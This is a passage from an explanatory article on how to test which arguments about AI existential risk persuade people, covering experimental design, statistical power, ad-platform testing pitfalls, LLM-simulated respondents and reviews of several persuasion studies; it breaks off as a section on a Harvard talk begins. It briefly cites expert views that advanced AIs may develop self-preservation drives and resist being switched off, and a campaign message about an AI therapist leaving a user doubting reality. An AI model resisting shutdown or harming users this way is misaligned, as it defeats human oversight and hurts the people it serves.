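# Testing persuasion on AI risk: what experiments can show, and why stated views resist change

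## What does it mean to A/B test persuasion on AI risk?

People who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity have tried for years to convince others through essays, open letters, talks and private conversations, but they disagree about which arguments work. A researcher can help settle this by randomly assigning people different messages and comparing what they say or do afterwards. Companies test web pages the same way and call it an A/B test, after the two versions, A and B. The method also applies to persuasion, but someone who has heard an argument cannot go back to never having heard it, a complication that does not arise with web pages.

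### The claim at issue

The claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Researchers call this possibility existential risk from AI, and informally call a person's estimate of its probability P(doom). In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the field think the danger is negligible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

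The dispute persists partly because the claim is about systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can check it against past cases. It also depends on technical premises that specialists disagree about. Among the 111 AI experts who responded to Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and the answers date from 2025 or earlier, so the survey is better evidence that experts disagree than of how many hold each view.

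A researcher testing messages about AI risk can measure whether and how far readers' views moved, but she can't check whether they moved towards the truth, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. If the subject were the boiling point of water at high altitude, she could look up the answer.

### The A/B test

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a green button sells more than a blue one. Software randomly sends each visitor to page A, with the blue button, or page B, with the green one, and records the outcome, which is whether the visitor buys. If 400 of 10,000 visitors buy on page A and 450 of 10,000 on page B, the rates are 4.0% and 4.5%. The gap of half a percentage point estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the green button changes the purchase rate compared with what it would have been if the same visitors had seen the blue one.

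Visitors are assigned to a page at random, so if the two groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, income, mood and everything else. If a shop instead used the green button in December and the blue one in January, it could not tell whether a difference in results came from the button or from Christmas.

The visitors who see the old page are the control group, which provides the comparison. In a test of persuasion, the control group usually reads something too, because reading any text before answering questions may shift the answers a little. Field, for example, gave some of his experts passages warning of the dangers of technology and gave others a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. The outcome measured might be a stated P(doom), support for a law, or a donation.

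### One listener, two messages

Now suppose that an advocate cares about one particular listener, Ruth, who advises a minister. Message A reports that many AI scientists are worried. Message B explains why a machine with almost any goal might resist people who try to switch it off. There are two answers that Ruth could give when the advocate asks how likely an AI catastrophe is: the answer she would give if A were the first message she heard, Y(A), and the answer she would give if B were the first, Y(B). Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. For Ruth, the effect of hearing B instead of A is

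τ = Y(B) − Y(A).

Suppose Y(A) is 10% and Y(B) is 20%, so B is the better message for Ruth by ten points. The advocate, who doesn't know this, gives her A first, and she says 10%. A week later he gives her B, and she says 12%. That 12% is her answer to B after A, which is a third quantity, and he can infer little from it about the 20% she would have said if given B alone. He can no longer measure that 20%, because he has already given her A. He may well conclude, wrongly, that B is weak because it added only two points.

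The influence of an earlier message on the response to a later one is called carryover. Ruth may want her second answer to fit with her first. She may have grown tired of the subject, or begun to wonder what the advocate wants from her. If the two messages share a premise, she has already heard part of B's argument in A, so B may change her answer less. Carryover can also make B more effective. A may persuade Ruth that serious people hold this worry, so she gives B more attention than she otherwise would have and says 30%. Doctors who compare two drugs in one patient can often wait until the first has left the body. But an argument that Ruth has understood may influence her permanently, and the news about AI changes while the advocate waits.

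The shop has the same problem with each of its visitors, since none of them can see both buttons first. This doesn't matter for measuring total sales, but it matters a good deal to an advocate trying to convince a single adviser to a minister.

### Many people once, or one person many times

Most researchers estimate an average instead of Ruth's own τ. In a between-person design, they randomly assign many people, half to A and half to B. Nobody hears a second message, so nothing carries over. The difference between the two group averages estimates the average τ across everyone in the study, but it doesn't reveal any individual's τ.

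A message can move people in opposite directions without changing the average. If B raises the answers of half the listeners by ten points and lowers those of the other half by ten, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looks only at the average will report that B does nothing. She can split the results by age, party or profession and estimate the effect in each group. But even a narrow group only shows her the average effect on people who resemble Ruth, so an advocate who uses that result to pick a message for Ruth is making a reasonable guess.

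In a within-person design, the same people hear several messages or answer the same question several times. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between people, which are often far larger than the effect of any message. The design suits questions such as whether Ruth's view drifts over a month of conversations. But the measured effect of each message after the first also reflects everything that came before it. Researchers can estimate this carryover by varying the order. If half the participants hear A then B and the other half hear B then A, their answers after the first message make up an ordinary A/B test, and comparing B in second place with B in first place shows the average carryover. Many studies use a simpler version in which participants give their view, read one message and give their view again, though the opening question, or pretest, may itself affect the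 later answer.

### Simulated listeners

Some researchers have tried a workaround that seems to remove the problem altogether. They describe a person to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and have it answer as that person would. The researcher can give the simulated Ruth message A, wipe the conversation, and start again with message B. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to survey questions about prices, writes the effect for simulated person i as

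τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the description of the person, t is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and g is the model's answer. Both terms on the right are observable. With human beings only one of them ever is.

The subtraction gives the difference between two outputs of a model, and there are reasons to doubt that this is the effect on any individual. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that the researcher builds the simulated person from a profile, so the human counterpart of the result is the average effect among all real people who fit that profile. That average may differ from the effect on Ruth. A change to the prompt can also change more than the message. If told that Ruth has just read an essay on extinction, for instance, a model may infer that she is the sort of person who reads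 such essays and adjust her other opinions to match.

Studies so far suggest that when models simulate experiments, they often predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. A large comparison by Ashokkumar and colleagues in 2026, summarised in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, found that predicted effects correlated strongly with human ones but systematically tended to be too large. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same survey experiment as human participants. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes of the effects and the pattern of who responded more or less varied from model to model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a review of this literature, also reports that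 interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, are harder to reproduce.

Giving a model more detail about a person improves its simulation of them less than one might expect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins" of real people, built by feeding a model each person's answers to over 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation across people between a person's answer and their twin's averaged 0.20. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the twins scored 0.748, simulations given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues estimate that, when the twins are used to predict a group's average answer, their typical error is about the same as that of a sample of ten people.

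The test closest to the present problem is about climate change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate the participants in an experiment where 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 psychological interventions or a control condition, and compared the results with those of two ordinary regression models. The language models reproduced individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were about twice as large, at 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

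When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, the error in the predicted effect grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A different prompt, which walked the model through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, cut the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but a researcher without the human results would have had no reliable way to know to choose it. Errors this large would hide the effect of a message on AI risk that raised the average P(doom) by one or two points. The three models were small and already dated in 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

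Training may also improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments, and the models' predictions improved even for studies that were not in the training data.

Simulated respondents also disagree with each other too little. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated Americans thought that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. A population with so few doubters and waverers is poorly suited to finding people whom an argument might move. For now, the reasonable use is the one *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends, screening out unpromising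 messages before a test on people.

### What counts as persuasion

All of this assumes that the researcher knows which outcome she wants to change. Persuasion studies measure widely different outcomes. Among those pooled by *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an automated system for combining research results, one measures how effective a message seems to its readers, another measures how likely people say they are to get a vaccine, and others measure support for a smoking ban or a ban on assault weapons. Studies of AI risk need to distinguish four outcomes: whether people find an argument compelling, change the probability they state, change what they privately believe, or take action.

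People can easily find an argument compelling without changing their stated probability of doom. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes informal polls in which about 570 members of the American public gave their P(doom), were shown one of several arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their P(doom) again. A control text, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, ranked third highest for compellingness and third lowest for raising P(doom). One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. The polls were small and not carefully checked for errors, but they are enough to show that ratings of an argument can't be used to measure whether it changed people's views.

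People can also change their answer without changing their belief. In the same polls, answers moved more in both directions when people used a slider, which AI Impacts thought was probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Some participants in any study will give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. Others may become more worried and not say so. One reader who commented on the polls doubted even the starting figures. The median answer was roughly a one-in-nine chance of extinction, and the reader argued that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected that. Researchers cannot observe private beliefs, so they infer them from whether a person's answers last, agree with one another and fit what the person does.

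Action is easier to observe than belief, and stated belief predicts it poorly. Among the human participants in the climate experiment, Li and Ji found a correlation of only 0.11 between belief and action, so differences in one account for about 1% of the differences in the other. Across the 11 interventions, the correlation between the effect on belief and the effect on action was −0.03, so an organiser who knew which intervention raised belief most would still know almost nothing about which one gets people to act. The correlation between belief and action was much higher among simulated participants, at 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt based on psychological theory. Organisers who relied on those figures would expect much more action from each person they persuaded than they would get.

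## How can a test show that one message works better than another?

Suppose a researcher has one group read an essay about the danger of AI and a control group read about something else. Each participant then rates, on a 10-point scale, how concerned they are that AI could cause human extinction, and the essay group's average is half a point higher. The essay may have caused the difference, or chance may have put more people who were already worried into the essay group. Random assignment doesn't rule out such an imbalance, especially when the groups are small.

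### How many people a test needs

Researchers often work out the size of each group with the formula

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Here n is the number of people in each group, δ is the true difference between the group averages that the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely individuals differ. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are conventional. The first sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the second sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists, which is the test's statistical power.

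The formula follows from the random error in the gap between two group averages. This error has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), called the standard error. The researcher reports a difference only if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. Her estimate will fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference only one time in five, so she will detect a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors four times in five. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

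If σ is 2.5 points, the researcher needs about 390 people per group to detect an essay that raises concern by 0.5 points compared with the control text. To tell that essay apart from one that raises concern by 0.6 points, she needs about 9,800 people per group. Because δ is squared, a difference five times smaller takes 25 times as many people.

A study with 390 people per group can therefore show that an essay works but usually can't show which of two essays works better. Suppose essay A beats the control by 0.40 points and essay B beats it by 0.30. A's effect is 2.2 standard errors and passes the test, while B's is 1.7 and fails. The gap between A and B is only 0.10 points, about half a standard error. Chance often produces gaps of that size, so it would be a mistake, though an easy one, to conclude that A works and B doesn't.

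Adding a pretest is usually the cheapest way to reduce these sample sizes. Much of σ comes from differences between people that existed before the study. If pretest answers correlate at r with the final answers, adjusting for them leaves 1 − r² of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.8 that is 36%, so the researcher needs about 140 people per group to detect the half-point effect and about 3,500 to separate the two essays. A later section discusses the risk that the pretest itself changes how people respond.

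Measuring whether an effect lasts takes even more people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition. The conversation moved support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale immediately afterward, and the effect was 0.21 points five weeks later. About a third of the participants did not return for the second survey. If σ stays the same, detecting the later effect with the same power takes about three times as many completed answers and nearly five times as many recruits.

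### How far apart messages usually are

To choose δ, the researcher needs some idea of how much messages differ in their effects. The best evidence comes from election advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every qualifying experiment that American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments on 617 video ads with over 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either an ad for a Democratic or left-leaning campaign or a placebo video, such as a warning about texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because the archive is complete, it includes the disappointing results that are often missing from published research.

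The average ad raised support by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and other races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Even identical ads would get different scores by chance, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and attributed the rest to the ads. The true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three groups. (The 1.4 figure is from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*; the article's text has 1.5.) Ads differed from one another by roughly half as much as the average ad's effect.

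This pattern may not hold for messages about AI risk, but it gives a starting point. If the average essay raises concern by 0.5 points and the standard deviation across essays is half that, two random essays will typically differ by a little under 0.3 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,200 people per group, or about 440 with a good pretest. Recruiting that many people per essay is feasible for a test of two essays, but it would be expensive for twenty.

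A campaign doesn't always need that much certainty. It has to run some ad, so it makes sense to run the one that scored highest, even if the lead could be luck. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, each ad cost $15,000 to produce, each test participant cost $2.50, and a campaign that did no testing spent $200 on advertising for each vote gained. Campaigns did best when they spent 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing. This gained a campaign with $5 million about 15,200 votes beyond the 25,000 it could have bought without testing, and a campaign with $1 million about 1,600 more votes than without testing. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, and the simulation assumes that ads keep the same relative advantages outside a survey. Still, the same reasoning applies to an advocate who has two essays and can publish only one. He can reasonably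 pick the one that did better in a small test, as long as he doesn't tell others that the test proved it better.

### The winner's curse

The highest score in a test of many messages tends to overstate that message's effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher tests 20 essays on 400 people each, and every essay raises concern by exactly 0.3 points. Each group's average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.125 points. The largest of 20 such errors is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, or 0.23 points, so the top essay will seem to raise concern by about 0.53 points. If the researcher tests it again on new people, the expected result is 0.3.

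The same thing happens when the essays really differ. The top-scoring essay is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky. The more essays the researcher compares, the more luck the winner is likely to have had.

She can correct for this by pulling each result towards the average:

corrected effect = μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (observed effect − μ).

In this formula, μ is the average effect of all the messages, τ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and s is the standard error of the result. In the 2020 presidential race, μ was 0.85 and τ was 0.34. Suppose an ad in that race scored 3 points with a standard error of 1. The fraction is about 0.10, so the corrected effect is about 1.1 points. When tests are large, s is small and the correction hardly matters.

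The other remedy is to run the test again with new participants. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shows why. In two preliminary rounds, people rated the persuasiveness of many short messages, and several scored higher than a control message. The researchers then gave four of them to separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One message, based on reciprocity, had at first seemed to work better, but when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant advantage. They thought the first result might have been a false positive, or that opinions about the pandemic might have hardened in the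 meantime.

### Adaptive designs

If a researcher divides her participants equally among 20 essays, most will read essays she later discards. In an adaptive design, she starts with equal groups and then assigns more of the new participants to the essays that are doing well. One common rule, Thompson sampling, gives each essay a share of the next batch equal to its current probability of being the best. If essay 7 has a 40% chance of being the best, 40% of the next batch read it. She learns more about the leading essays without recruiting more participants.

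The results can mislead if opinion shifts during the test, as it easily can with AI in the news every week. Suppose that essays A and B are equally good. On Monday, 100 people read each essay, and the average concern is about 5 in both groups. A happens to be slightly ahead, so on Tuesday 180 people read A and only 20 read B. Overnight, news of an AI accident has raised everyone's concern by one point. Over the two days, A's readers average 5.64 and B's average 5.17. A seems almost half a point better, but only because a larger share of its readers had seen the news.

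The researcher can avoid this by comparing people within the same day, or by weighting each person's answer by the inverse of the probability that they would get the essay they were given. She can only do the weighting if she saved those probabilities. In 2020 Swayable changed its probabilities during its studies, mainly to keep the groups even, and did not save them. Hewitt and colleagues concluded from the balance between the groups that this did little harm. But in 11 studies Swayable had added or removed an ad partway through and then changed everyone's chances, so Hewitt and colleagues had to discard all the data collected after the change.

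Adaptive designs also tend to underrate essays that start badly, because an essay that is unlucky in the first batch gets few readers afterwards and its low average has little chance to recover. A researcher who wants to know the size of an effect, and not only which essay to use, should therefore finish by splitting readers equally between the control text and the two or three leading essays.

### Why ad platforms' A/B tests can mislead

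Instead of running a survey, an advocate can compare two ads with Facebook's or Google's A/B testing tool. This is cheap and measures real clicks and sign-ups, but the people who see ad A may differ from those who see ad B, even though the platform assigns users at random.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how this happens. The platform first splits the audience at random into users who are eligible for ad A and users who are eligible for ad B. It then chooses which of the eligible users will actually see the ad, through an auction that depends partly on how relevant it predicts the ad will be to each user. Because the ads differ, the platform looks for different people. The term for this is divergent delivery. It can even reverse the result, as in this invented example, where the outcome is signing a petition:

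| | Ad A: extinction | Ad B: jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology enthusiasts who sign | 4% | 5% |
| Other people who sign | 1% | 2% |
| Enthusiasts' share of those who see the ad | 80% | 20% |
| Overall signing rate | 3.4% | 2.6% |

Ad B does better with both kinds of people. Ad A wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to enthusiasts, who sign more petitions about AI whichever ad they see.

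Braun and Schwartz ran into the problem in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. Facebook showed their 14 ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. For the two public service announcements used as controls, the share was 57.0% for one about school attendance and 50.8% for one about a youth athletics league. An experimenter could correct for gender, which Facebook reports, but not for the much larger set of facts that the platform uses to predict interest and doesn't disclose.

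Adding a group that sees no ad doesn't solve this. The platform can withhold ad A from a random share of the people it would have chosen for A, and do the same for B. That gives a sound estimate of each ad's effect on its own audience. But the two audiences still differ, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show which message works better.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests run on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. It compared the audiences in each test on age, gender and other basic facts, and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for ad ranking. By chance alone, about 5% of the comparisons would have shown a statistically significant difference, but 25% did. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was 5%.

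Four of the five authors work for Meta, and they argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how it will do with Facebook's targeting, and the A/B test measures that. This is a fair point, and Braun and Schwartz agree that the test's usefulness depends on the experimenter's purpose. They object to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, according to *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of their study. An advocate who only wants petition signatures from Facebook can use the tool as it is, but it may mislead him if he wants to know which argument to put in a speech.

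Burtch and colleagues also show that an experimenter can reduce the imbalance by giving every ad the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. They found no sign of imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three tests in their main sample qualified, and a search over two years found 17 more. An outside researcher can copy these settings, but she can't check whether doing so reduced the imbalance without access to the 72 numbers.

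For most questions about arguments, it is safer to recruit people into a survey first and then randomise which message they read. This is less realistic, because survey participants read messages that they would scroll past at home. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that an ad's effect in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, looked at 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns in general elections almost never persuaded a meaningful number of voters. Researchers can still use a survey to find the better message if every message's effect shrinks by the same proportion in the field, but Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of that assumption.

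### The Seismic Foundation's test of 18 messages

Comparing 18 messages by showing each one to a separate group could take over 20,000 people. MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, needs far fewer people because each participant judges many messages. The researcher shows participants a few messages at a time and asks which is the most compelling and which is the least. The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling and subtract how often they picked it as least compelling.

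*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used MaxDiff to compare ways of talking about AI. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI. The team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

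Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children got similar scores, while those about mental health varied a lot. One mental health message, in which a speaker describes an AI therapist that left them doubting what was real, scored so low that the theme's average would have been about zero without it.

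The results also varied by group. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, and Trump voters were among the few groups drawn to messages about weapons of mass destruction. The paper's abstract overstates the findings by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the paper's results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

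Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The test can't support that much, because it had no control group and didn't measure respondents' views before and after they saw the messages. MaxDiff always ranks some messages above others, so it would have produced a ranking even if all 18 messages changed people's minds or none did. A message about extinction could come last and still raise concern more than reading nothing would.

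The test also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they acted on them. The team wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but according to their description of the method, respondents chose the most and least compelling message. In the team's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people found most compelling may therefore do little to get them to act politically.

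Researchers disagree about how closely preference tracks persuasion. Chen and colleagues write that how effective a message seems is rarely correlated with how effective it is. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* says the two often go together, but that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. The text about music in the AI Impacts polls is one example where preference and persuasion differed. So an organisation that uses MaxDiff to cut 18 messages down to four, and then tests those four properly, may have discarded the best one.

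The paper's theory is that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help to prevent catastrophes too. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could instead end in shallow measures such as parental controls. Even if the theory is right, a message about jobs might win a signature without changing the signer's view of extinction risk, so an advocate who wants people to believe that AI could kill everyone would need to measure that belief.

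Three short messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and better-written ones might work better. The paper acknowledges that it could compare only a limited number of messages. All four authors work for organisations involved in campaigning or policy: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that published a summary under the title *From catastrophic to concrete*. They set out to find messages that would mobilise people, and their paper also argues for the strategy that the results favour. The ranking could still be right, but a test by people with no stake in the strategy would be useful.

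### Can experts pick the best message without a test?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the theme of a message matters more than how it is written. If a general rule like that were reliable, advocates could apply it instead of paying for tests. Political campaigns have had many more chances to find such rules, but the results are discouraging.

Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants label the ads in the archive by features such as tone, speaker, emotion and use of facts, then checked which features went with larger effects. They made 39 comparisons across the different kinds of election, and a feature predicted the effect significantly and in the same direction every time in only one of them. That one was in 2020, when pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate more, though they weren't consistently better at winning votes. Features that went with larger effects in 2018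 often didn't in 2020.

The results of a test can still be useful by the time the campaign acts on them. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed several studies in which researchers had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. So a test may be a good guide to how the same message will do in the near future, but a poor one for writing the next message.

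In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked whether professionals can judge what persuades people in ways that such labels miss. They collected 172 written political messages and compared people's predictions with the messages' measured effects. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both practitioners and the public did barely better than chance, and practitioners did no better than the public.

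Expertise seems to help in some cases. *Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a study in which 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. The two findings are compatible, since the tasks and topics were different, but neither suggests that advocates should trust their instincts about which argument for AI risk will work best.

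All three groups in the mask study also overestimated the messages' effects. People who plan tests of persuasion are likely to make the same mistake and may recruit too few participants as a result, because an effect half as large as expected takes four times as many people to detect.

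## What happened when members of the public read or heard arguments about AI risk?

People who read or hear an argument that AI could destroy humanity usually become slightly more worried, on average. Researchers have found this with long essays, news headlines, videos and an evening lecture. But many of the studies had no control group, so it is often unclear how much of the increase came from the argument and how much from answering the same question twice.

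### Four essays and a placebo

Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes one of the oldest tests, and one of the few with a placebo. Alexander was drafting an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether the existing ones were better. In his call for participants, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), he invited everyone, especially people who thought the idea of AI risk was stupid. More than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, took part.

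Alexander assigned each person a text by the last digit of their birth date, which has nothing to do with views on AI, so this was about as good as assigning texts at random. Four of the texts argued that AI is dangerous: an article from the blog Wait But Why, Alexander's own draft, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. People whose digit was 8 or 9 read the placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their text.

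Alexander had chosen his main question in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answer rose by 0.5 points. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the gap was less than a point, since all five groups averaged between 5 and 6. The differences between the four AI essays were not significant.

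Some essays may still have been better than others. With about 700 readers per text, and if answers varied as much as assumed in the previous section, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just under 0.4 points between two essays. It would usually have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

Participants also rated separate steps of the argument. The average rating for the chance that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for human-level AI arriving before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9. Alexander expected each essay to raise ratings most on the steps it discussed most, but found little sign of that. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers at every step, although the data were too noisy to tell. If he is right, an advocate can't tell from which answers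 changed which premise persuaded someone.

A month later, Alexander surveyed the participants again. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. By one reader's count, only 2,347 of the original 3,627 participants came back, and the reader wondered whether those who stayed away disliked the topic, which would make the remaining group more worried. Alexander replied that the original rise happened within the first survey, before anyone could drop out. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, but not for the claim that it lasted. The placebo group corrects for dropouts only if similar people left every group. The follow-up form, which Alexander announced in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016), also had no option at first for birth dates ending in 8, which covered half the placebo group. He fixed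 this after a reader pointed it out.

Another reader objected that people who have just read an essay about the danger of AI, on the site of a blogger they like, may say out of politeness that they are more concerned. The placebo doesn't remove this demand effect, because an essay about simulations doesn't put the same pressure on its readers. Alexander pointed out that several placebo readers had been puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI, so they hadn't recognised it as a placebo. But readers of the other four essays could still tell which view those essays were meant to promote. Partly to limit this problem, he had asked only half the participants for their view beforehand. A later section compares the two halves.

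### Before and after, without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, according to its *Paper Summary*. Participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

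Some of that rise may come from the survey's design. People answered a question about AI and extinction, watched Elon Musk warn about AI, and then saw the same question again, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. A control group that watched something else would have shown how much answers rise without a warning, but it would not have removed the effect of guessing.

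The Observatory also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted a video or article as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards, or who mentioned AI for the first time. By that measure, between 26% and 64% of people became more aware, depending on the video or article. But the measure counts people who ranked AI lower the same as people who didn't change, so random changes can only raise the percentage. Mentioning AI is also weak evidence of greater awareness when someone has just watched a video about it.

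Videos raised the extinction estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference. The two videos featured Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, while the four articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The result could therefore be due to the famous speakers, their particular arguments or the medium. *AI X-risk in the News*, a report on the Observatory's follow-up study, has the same problem. An item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale, and the report suggests that trusted sources may persuade people more. To test that, the Observatory would need to show people the same article under different mastheads.

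*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which Noah Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk and then judge whether it had affected their own concern. Twenty of them were his friends and family. In all, 79% said they were more concerned, and Wilson concludes that people's views of AI risk are "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

Wilson asked participants to judge how much a text had changed their concern, which people often do poorly, and did not measure their concern before and after. The answer options also favored increased concern, since participants could say they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned, but only "less concerned" in the other direction. Wilson also cites a "medium" effect size of 0.228 as a sign that the texts had a moderate impact. That statistic, Cohen's f, measures how far the four texts' results differed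 from one another, so it would be zero even if all four had made everyone much more concerned. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant, so the pilot gives little evidence about which one works best.

### An evening at Harvard

Having people read a short text alone is a weak test of persuasion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then discussed AI risk for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought.

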